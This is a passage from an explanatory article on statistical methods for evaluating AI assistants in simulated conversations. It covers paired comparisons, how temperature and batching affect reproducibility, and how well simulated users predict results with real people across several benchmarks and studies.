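Errors by the simulated user may cause some of the additional failures. A language model classified 25% of the branched messages and 28% of the ordinary ones as missing the purpose of the task. Branching does not seem to make this problem worse, but both rates are high. Branching also selects unusual replies by design, so the failure rate of branched conversations is not an estimate of accuracy. The method helps developers find weaknesses, but they still need independent runs to estimate the mean and pass^k.

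### Comparing two assistants

Whether one assistant is better than another is easier to establish than how good either of them is, provided both attempt the same tasks. If dᵢ is the difference between their average scores on task i, and d̄ is the mean of these differences, the paired standard error is

SE = √[ Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ]

Tasks that are easy or hard for both assistants contribute little, because their scores cancel out in dᵢ.

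Suppose assistant A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while assistant B always solves those 60 and eight more. Comparing 60% with 68% as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives a standard error of 6.8 points, so the 8-point difference could easily be chance. Pairing the results task by task reduces the standard error to 2.7 points, and the difference is clearly significant. If B instead solved 20 tasks that A failed and failed 12 that A solved, the difference would still be 8 points, but the paired standard error would be 5.6 points and the result would be inconclusive. Pairing therefore helps most when the two assistants tend to fail the same tasks.

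Wang calculates the gain from averaging repeated runs on HumanEval, whose 164 programming problems also supplied instructions for sharded simulation. The table shows the smallest difference between two typical models scoring near 50% that is significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
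| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together. Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging removes most of the prediction noise, which Wang found to be the larger of the two in most paired comparisons. These results come from tests without a simulated user. In a simulated conversation, the user's messages also vary from run to run, so averaging is probably at least as valuable there. Paired runs are also less closely matched than in a written test, because two assistants that start with the same task soon receive different messages.

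Wang's rule of thumb for published results with only one run per task is that the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p) / N). For two agents near 60% on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, that is about 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, an experiment needs the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points here. Many differences that developers report are much smaller.

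Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before an experiment to decide how many runs it needs. They also advise estimating the mean from several runs and reporting it with pass@k and pass^k. In their view, an improvement of two or three points based on single runs may be only noise.

Leaderboards need a further correction because they compare many models at once. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison with such a correction and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

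Even a significant paired difference applies only to the simulated user in the experiment. In τ-Emotion-Bench, the two best agents changed places when a different model played the customer. More runs with either simulated customer would make the agents' measured accuracy with that customer more precise, but testing whether the ranking depends on the simulated customer requires an experiment with several of them.

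## The temperature of the assistant and of the simulated user

Testers repeat runs because the same task rarely leads to the same conversation twice. Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks the most probable word, can reduce this variation without extra runs. This works fairly well when the assistant receives the whole task in one message. In a conversation it removes much less of the variation, and it can also change the average score.

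### How one word changes the rest of a conversation

Suppose the assistant has been told that Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, and its next reply can begin in one of three ways, each with its own probability. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%.

| First word of the reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So", leading to an answer of 3 hours | 70% | 88% | 100% |
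| "Does", leading to a question about delays | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| "Let", leading to a discussion of the method | 5% | under 1% | 0% |

The probability that two runs begin with the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible first words. It rises from about 56% at T = 1 to 79% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. Lowering the temperature makes the assistant more consistent, but in this example consistently wrong, because the most probable opening leads to a premature answer.

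Because both models read the whole conversation before each message, the first word also affects later turns. The simulated user will probably mention the melting next if it is asked about delays, but after "3 hours" it may mention Jay's sister instead.

The simulated user has its own temperature, which in sharded simulation affects both how the user phrases a message and which shard it reveals. An assistant at temperature 0 can repeat its replies only if the user's messages are the same each time, and they seldom are. Nakash and colleagues ran τ-bench with the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at 0.7. Repeated conversations about the same task were word-for-word identical for only the first 0.5–0.6% of their length.

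### Nine combinations of temperatures

Laban and Hayashi tested whether lower temperatures make assistants more reliable in conversation. They took 40 instructions, ten from each of the four right-or-wrong tasks, and ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them at temperatures of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. In SHARDED they also varied the simulated user's temperature across the same three values, for nine combinations. With 20 runs per instruction, this produced 24,000 conversations. The table shows average unreliability in points.

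| Assistant and its temperature | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED, user at 1.0 | SHARDED, user at 0.5 | SHARDED, user at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 49.8 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini at 0.5 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini at 0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 51.0 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o at 1.0 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o at 0.5 | 8.0 | 17.8 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
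| GPT-4o at 0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 29.7 |

In FULL, lowering the assistant's temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut unreliability by more than half for GPT-4o-mini and by 84% for GPT-4o. In SHARDED, about 30 points of unreliability remained even with the assistant and the simulated user both at 0. This figure is an average over instructions. With 20 runs, an instruction counts as 100 points if the assistant solves it in 3 to 17 of them, and as at most 10 points otherwise, so an average of 30 means that each assistant still had mixed results on about a quarter of the instructions. Laban and Hayashi conclude that lowering the temperature does not remedy unreliability in conversation, and they ask developers to bring unreliability below 15 points at a temperature of 1.

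Lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1.0 to 0 also reduced unreliability, from 49.8 to 38.5 with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant at temperature 1.0. The assistant had not changed, so part of its measured unreliability comes from the simulator.

The size of that part depends on the assistant. Lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.2 to 32.3, averaged over the assistant's three temperature settings. Lowering the assistant's temperature left unreliability at about 40, averaged over the user's three settings. For GPT-4o, the user's temperature made a difference of only 4 points, and the assistant's made a difference of 8.

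These averages are more trustworthy than single cells, because each cell covers only 40 instructions and moves by more than 2 points when one instruction changes from mixed to consistent results. With GPT-4o-mini at 1.0, for example, unreliability was lower with the user at 0.5 than with the user at 0, probably by chance. Laban and Hayashi write that GPT-4o-mini did not benefit from a lower assistant temperature at any user setting, but with the user at 0 its unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5. That fall amounts to three or four instructions, too few to establish a benefit. The table also gives no mean scores, and unreliability on right-or-wrong tasks depends heavily on the mean.

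Randomness in one participant seems to be enough to make a conversation unpredictable. When the simulated user's temperature was 1.0, GPT-4o-mini was as unreliable at temperature 0 as at 1.0, presumably because it was responding to different messages in every run.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

If both models always picked the most probable word and calculated the probabilities identically each time, all 20 runs would be the same and unreliability would be 0. The remaining 30 points must therefore come from differences in the calculations, which small rounding errors can cause. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each 0.4 would be lost in rounding. Adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 would give 101.

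Laban and Hayashi attribute the variation at temperature 0 to this kind of rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) considers that explanation incomplete, because rounding alone does not explain why the order of the additions changes between runs. It cites work by Horace He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who in September 2025 traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many people together, in batches whose size depends on current traffic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The assistant's answer about Jay's snowballs can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

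The differences are tiny and usually don't change which word is most probable, but they can when two words are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much word probabilities vary between identical requests on several types of hardware. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

A longer text is more likely to contain a near-tie. Suppose each word has a 0.1% chance of differing from the previous run, independently of the others. A 100-word answer then stays identical about 90% of the time, but a 2,000-word conversation only about 14% of the time. This may be why temperature 0 stabilised FULL so much more than SHARDED.

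Prefix caching, like batching, can change a model's results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this technique, in which a server stores its calculations for the opening of a text and reuses them when the same opening comes up again. Reuse changes how much text the server processes in one pass, which can change the results even when the server handles one request at a time. Conversations are probably more exposed to this than single questions, because each turn sends the whole history again. The paper also cites a comparison in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

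Since 2025, developers have found several ways to make output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's method makes each result independent of the batch, and SGLang, a program for running language models, has an optional deterministic mode. These methods slow generation. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, but serving it with the batch-independent method reduced the server's total output by 56%. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes parts where necessary only for requests that need deterministic output. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the calculations and produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than the batch-independent method. Testers who run a model on their own computers can use such tools, but those who pay for access to a company's model depend on what the company offers.

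Deterministic software makes a score repeatable without making the assistant more reliable. Twenty runs at temperature 0 would produce the same conversation 20 times, so measured unreliability would be 0 for any assistant. On the quarter of instructions with mixed results, whether that one conversation succeeded would depend on details such as the exact wording of a prompt. To learn how an assistant usually performs, testers still need several different conversations. They could generate these at a higher temperature and keep each one repeatable by also fixing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices.

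### Agents at temperature 0

Temperature can change the average score as well as the spread. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their software-repair agents at the temperature recommended by each model's developers and at 0. They paired three models with two programs that gave the models their tools, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved in five of the six pairings.

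| Model | Tools | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.4 |

At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one set of tools and 15 with the other, far more than the variation between runs could explain. Bjarnason and colleagues infer that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2 showed no significant change, but its temperature fell only from 0.2 to 0, so it probably lost little exploration. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Devstral-2 is less sensitive to temperature than DeepSWE-preview. Testing DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 would seriously understate its performance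 at the recommended setting.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier either. The standard deviation between complete runs was 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, and it did not fall in any of the six pairings. Each standard deviation comes from ten runs and is uncertain by about a quarter, so the apparent increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large reduction one might expect.

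Runs of the same task stayed identical for longer at temperature 0, but they still diverged very early in runs of thousands of tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django behaves. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then, in one run, the model wrote that it would search for the component, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it looked in only one file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

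These agents had no simulated user, but the same thing happens in tests with one. *VitaBench* (2025), which tests agents on everyday service tasks, set the temperature to 0 and still found that small disturbances grew into different conversations. It used four runs per task, a number chosen after analysing 32 trials.

In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) measured how often individual results change at temperature 0. Their coding agents worked on 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. They compared two runs with the same model, MiniMax M2.7. In one run, a second system inspected the web page after a failed first attempt and reported what it found. Since this feedback came only after the first attempt, they treat any difference between first attempts as noise. The result of the first attempt differed in 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and in 104 of 820 (12.7%) in a similar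 comparison with GLM-5.

Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the agents' environment rather than to the models' choice of words. For instance, a web server sometimes had not started when the agent first contacted it, or a command exceeded its 60-second limit in only one of the runs. These events did occur, but they did not separate their effect from the models'. Both models also ran on other companies' servers, where batching could have changed their output. Such delays should matter less in τ-bench, where the agent works with a simple invented database.

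The figure of 11.5% also overstates how often a single attempt changes. When an agent fails a task twice, the test skips the rest of the project and counts those tasks as failures. One early difference can therefore change many results, and in one project all seven tasks that had passed in the first run failed in the second. Feedback can also affect later first attempts, because an agent that solves a task after feedback gets to try the next one, so the two runs were not a pure repetition. Still, results varied widely even in projects where neither run used feedback. In one, the agent solved half of the tasks in the first run and none in the second.

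Testers therefore still need to repeat runs at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

### The user's temperature and the average score

The sharded experiment showed that the simulated user's temperature can affect the spread between runs. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on the average result across runs. The benchmark has 35 tasks in which an agent must help a simulated user without breaking security rules. GPT-4o-mini played the user at three temperatures, and nine agents ran at deterministic settings, five times per task.

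| User's temperature | Conversations | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,575 | .716 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | .719 |
| 1.0 | 1,575 | .730 |

None of the differences is significant. If the conversations are treated as independent, these results are compatible with a true difference of 4 points between temperatures 0 and 1.0, but an effect as large as the 15-point range that Jain and Sandhu found when they swapped the model playing the user is very unlikely. The choice of user model therefore seems to affect the average score much more than its temperature does.

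The average can stay stable even when results change for particular kinds of task. In one of the eight domains, where the agent had to protect customer records, its pass rate rose by 15 percentage points when the simulated user's temperature went from 0 to 1.0. That domain has only four tasks, so the change may come from one or two of them.

The result is compatible with the sharded experiment. Varied user messages can help in some runs and hurt in others, which widens the spread of results without changing the average. Aleksandrov and colleagues did not publish a measure of consistency for each temperature, so their sweep cannot show whether this happened. The user's role in the tasks also differs. In sharded simulation, the user's choices determine when the assistant learns each fact, whereas many of the security tasks depend on something the agent reads in a document or a colleague's note.

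### Settings in published tests

Published tests use quite different combinations.

| Test | Assistant or agent | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (τ-bench) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Laban and Hayashi, main experiment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nakash and colleagues | 0 | 0.7 |
| Aleksandrov and colleagues | deterministic | 0, 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 0, and 0.2 to 1.0 | none |

Nakash and colleagues say they used the settings of the original τ-bench, but Yao and colleagues set the simulated customer's temperature to 1.0 there. The difference of 0.3 probably has little effect on the mean, but it could affect pass^k, which depends on how much conversations vary.

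τ-bench's combination suits one particular question, namely whether an agent handles the same request correctly however the customer happens to phrase it. The agent's temperature of 0 keeps down the randomness in its own choices, and the customer's temperature of 1.0 supplies variety. To estimate how well a product works for its customers, testers would do better to run the agent at the temperature the product uses, since a model like DeepSWE-preview can score very differently at 0.

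Testers cannot always set the temperature, because this depends on the provider and the reasoning mode as well as on the model. OpenAI's interface did not accept a temperature for GPT-5.4 when Yang and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort. They used GPT-5.4 to inspect the web pages in some runs and GLM-5 in others, and they list no temperature for GPT-5.4. They ran MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0, all with extended reasoning switched off.

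When a company fixes a reasoning model's temperature, outside testers cannot repeat the part of Laban and Hayashi's experiment that varied the assistant's temperature. They can still vary the simulated user's temperature if they choose a model that allows it. Reasoning models may also vary more from run to run, because they write a long chain of reasoning before each reply and two runs can diverge at any word of it. In the Django example, the two runs diverged in the model's reasoning, before the agent had used any tools.

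## Whether simulated scores predict results with real people

Suppose a company tests two customer-service agents with simulated customers, and agent A succeeds in 80% of conversations and agent B in 75%. If A succeeds in only 66% of conversations with real customers and B in 69%, the simulated scores are too high for both agents and rank them in the wrong order. If both agents instead did 14 points worse with real customers, the simulated scores would still be too high but would rank the agents correctly. Even if the simulated and real success rates matched exactly, the agents might fail for different reasons with real customers, and developers who studied the simulated failures would then fix the wrong problems.

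Each use of a simulated score therefore needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent will succeed in 80% of real conversations | The same tasks with people and with simulated users, for that agent |
| Agent A is better than agent B | The same comparison for several agents |
| Most failures have a particular cause | Failed conversations of both kinds, sorted into the same categories |

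### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. About 340 people each attempted four tasks. The researchers removed names and personality directions, such as Mei Davis's sadness, so that participants would behave like themselves.

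To compare the results, they calculated a calibration error over the six difficulty groups:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people in group i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, with success rates of 0%, 50% and 100% in simulation and 30%, 50% and 70% with people. Both averages are 50% because the errors in the first and third groups cancel out, but the calibration error is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20 points.

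In the experiment, the six groups' simulated scores were spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average was 50% by design. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
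| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

A simulated score of 50% was about right on average for speakers of Standard American English but 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers recruited only White participants for the first group and only Black participants for the second, so the gap may reflect differences between the groups other than dialect. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

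The prediction also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At most one of these rates can be a good estimate of success with people, although the 9-point difference is smaller than the 15 points Jain and Sandhu found among seven simulated users.

### Chance and the hardest tasks

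GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users understate an agent's success on the hardest tasks. But they classed these tasks as hardest because all five runs had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. If GPT-4o's true success rate on a task with the simulated customer is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five runs in a row, but still a 20% chance of succeeding in a sixth.

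The size of this effect can be estimated. If all success rates between 0% and 100% are equally common among the tasks, a task with c successes in n runs has an expected success rate of

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

For no successes in five runs, this is 1/7, or 14%. Fitting a mix of easy and hard tasks to GPT-4o's published τ-bench results gives about 13%. Chance would therefore account for nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. The rest may be a real effect, but the group has only three tasks, and their true average could easily be 7 points above or below 14%.

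There is better evidence for the opposite error, that simulated users make tasks look too easy. Tasks with three successes in five simulated runs have an expected success rate of 57%, close to the observed 60%, so selecting them by simulated score introduces little bias. Yet the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with people on these tasks. If the six groups have about equal weight, the published averages also imply that the agent did no better with people than in simulation in any group except the hardest, even though chance should have raised the rate for tasks with one or two successes in five runs.

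Selection also inflates the calibration error. Under the same assumption, even a simulated user who behaved exactly like real people would show an error of about 11 points, because five runs measure a task's difficulty imprecisely. The error is 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, barely above that level, but 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Selection does not distort the comparison between the two dialects, because both groups attempted the same tasks.

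The difficulty groups were also unstable in a further experiment. When the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite expressions and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different group. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but if the second test also had five runs per task, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even if the prompt had stayed the same. The new prompt lowered the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4, and changes this small may also be due to chance.

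Testers can easily fix this problem by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing real people's results with a second set.

### Medical advice

The gap between simulated and real users was larger in a randomised trial of medical self-assessment. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms that might occur at home, drawn from ten scenarios for which doctors had agreed on the right response. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would.

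The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant, 300 in total.

| Who answered | Right level of care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients with an assistant | 57.3% | 60.7% |
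| People with an assistant | below 44.2% | below 34.5% |

The simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than people did, though their rate was much closer to people's than the rate for the assistants alone. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

Simulated scores also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. For the level of care, each 10-point increase in a scenario's simulated score went with an increase of only 2 to 3 points in people's score, depending on the assistant (a slope of 0.2 to 0.3). The relationship is weak partly because the simulated scores were extreme. If simulated scores jump between 0% and 100% while people's scores range from 20% to 70%, the slope has to be well below 1 even when the same scenarios are hard for both. For naming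 conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no positive relationship. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error.

When the assistants in the 2024 trial had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so most of the loss in accuracy came from communication. Today's models have more medical knowledge, but that would not necessarily improve communication.

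### Training on people's conversations

In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman compared simulated and real users on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered the questions after a conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user, with and without training on people's conversations about 60% of the questions. They tested how well each version predicted people's accuracy on the other 40%. As a baseline, they used the assistant's accuracy when it received the whole question directly.

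| Prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked directly | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

The correlations measure how well a method predicts which questions people will get right. Simulating a conversation with an untrained user predicted this less well than asking the assistant the questions directly. The untrained user seldom reproduced people's mistakes and greatly overestimated their accuracy. Training removed part of the problem, but for Llama the trained user's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the direct questions. Much of the remaining error could be noise, because the dataset has only about nine human conversations for each pairing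 of question and assistant.

The result supports using the trained user for new questions of the same kind, but it does not show that the trained user could predict results for a new assistant, because the training data included conversations with both assistants.

### Different causes of failure

To find out whether agents fail for the same reasons with people as with simulated customers, Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for task difficulty, and judged who was at fault.

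| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| User alone | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones. The exact shares are uncertain with samples of this size, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who read only the simulated failures would find many mistakes by the agent but miss many of the misunderstandings that occur with people.

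The mix of mistakes also differed between simulated users and people. The agent left out or misstated required information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2–23.6% of human ones, depending on the group of participants. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations and 7.6–13.3% of human ones. For Mei Davis's task, simulation would therefore overstate how often the agent leaves out the refund figure and understate how often it makes an unwanted exchange.

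Some of the failures attributed to users are probably the simulator's role-playing errors, so the share of user errors among real customers may well be below 62.2%. But real customers also leave out details, and an agent can prevent some of the resulting failures by asking for them.

In the medical trial, communication failed in both directions. Bean and colleagues examined 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the participant's first message lacked necessary information. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants named one in barely a third of their answers. A benchmark that scores only the assistant's messages would therefore count many conversations as successes even though the participant's answer named no relevant condition.

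### Ranking nine assistants

Studies with one agent, like that of Seshadri and colleagues or the 451-person study of τ-bench, cannot test whether simulation ranks agents correctly. Dou and colleagues had people rate nine assistants for SimulatorArena, then ran simulated conversations about the same maths problems and documents and had GPT-4o rate those conversations. Their best simulated users each received a profile of one participant, which described, for example, how long the person's messages were, how often they asked for clarification and, for documents, what style they wanted.

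They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Their main results compare 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. They also reported the correlation for the ranking of the nine assistants.

| Task and simulated user | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 0.61 | 0.97 |
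| Maths, best profile | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, best profile | 0.70 | 0.37 |

For maths, a simulated user without any profile produced almost the same ranking of the nine assistants as people did, but for documents even the best profile produced a ranking that agreed poorly with people's. The headline correlation of about 0.7 on both tasks therefore does not measure how well simulation ranks assistants.

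The poor result for documents is partly due to people finding most of the assistants about equally good. They rated the two Phi-3 models clearly lower, but all other average ratings lay between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10. With about 50 conversations per assistant, such small differences are largely noise, and a second group of people might also have ranked the seven differently. Simulation did separate the two Phi-3 models from the rest, but it could not order the rest.

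The benefit of profiles is also uncertain, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict. A student who got impatient with a poor tutor would have a profile that mentions impatience, and the simulated student would bring that impatience to the same tutor. A fairer test would take a person's profile from a conversation with one assistant and use it to predict that person's rating of a different assistant.

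These rankings are also based on ratings rather than accuracy. People who worked with Phi-3 medium solved 79% of their maths problems, the highest share for any assistant, but gave it the second-lowest rating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports better agreement with the same human ratings when a specially trained simulator judges the assistant turn by turn. But that simulator read the real conversations, so the result shows that it can judge an assistant's replies, not that its own conversations would produce the same ranking.

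### Reacting to a bad assistant

To rank assistants correctly, a simulated user has to respond differently to good and bad ones. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants. One was helpful, and the other misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue badly. In 4,146 conversations, 897 people talked to the assistants without knowing which one they were using, then rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23 respectively.

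The researchers compared three simulated users. One had only written instructions, one received similar human conversations as examples, and one was trained on human conversations. In the key test, the last two learned only from conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. In a post about the same work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the simulated user with only written instructions as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. A test with that user would understate the difference between the two assistants.

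None of the three could pass for a person. A detector trained to tell simulated from human conversations was right 99% of the time, and a simple program that only counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Simulated users can therefore react to an assistant's faults roughly as people do and still be easy to recognise, so a low human-likeness score does not by itself mean that a ranking is wrong.

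The test covers one bad assistant with obvious faults. Developers usually want to compare two reasonably good versions of a product, and people's reactions to such small differences are harder to reproduce. These reactions are also hard to measure. The language model's satisfaction ratings, based on the transcripts, correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (0.165), and the ratings of human readers did no better (0.155).

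### Replaying recorded coding sessions

Another way to keep a simulated user close to real behaviour is to build it from a recording. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The recorded messages may not fit what a new agent does, so a language model extracts what the developer wanted, the criteria for accepting the work, and the circumstances that prompted each request. During a replay, the simulated developer checks the new agent's work against this list after every turn. For example, it objects to a premature code change only if the new agent has made one.

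The score depends on the share of goals the agent meets, s, and on how much help it needs:

score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated developer sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 90% of the goals but needs eight messages where the real session needed five, it scores 90 × 6/9 = 60.

As a check, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with an agent instructed either to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to or to avoid them. The agent instructed to avoid them should do better, and with SWE-WhatIf as the simulated user it won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulated users, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be due to chance. However, in 52% of the replays, the simulated developer asked for extra work that the real one had never requested.

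SWE-WhatIf then ranked five current models on 58 tasks and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. The two rankings put nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order. SWE-Together, an earlier benchmark with a simulated developer, agreed with Agent Arena on eight. A random ranking would agree on nine or more pairs only about 4% of the time, so SWE-WhatIf's ranking seems to contain some real information about users' preferences. But a difference of one pair is too small to show that it predicts those preferences better than SWE-Together does.

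The ranking also changed with the kind of user. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on events during the session, and fourth on the 23 in which some did. Each model was replayed once per task, so these positions are uncertain, but they suggest that a ranking that is correct for a benchmark's own mix of users can be wrong for a different mix.

Sixteen developers also read replays of their own sessions. They said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not at all. Fourteen then changed their ranking of the agents, but they did not work with those agents afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the new rankings were more accurate.

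### Checking a small sample with people

Few developers can afford to test every task with people, but they can test some of them and compare the results with a large simulated run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 500 simulated tasks. People then attempt 50 of these, chosen at random, and the agent succeeds in 62%, compared with 76% in simulation on the same 50. An obvious correction is to subtract the difference from the full simulated score:

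estimate = 78 + (62 − 76) = 64%

If 12 of the 50 tasks succeeded only in simulation and 5 only with people, the success rate would be 14 points lower with people, with a standard error of 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −30 to +2 points, so 50 pairs of conversations would not be enough to show that the simulated score is too high. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take nearly 500 pairs.

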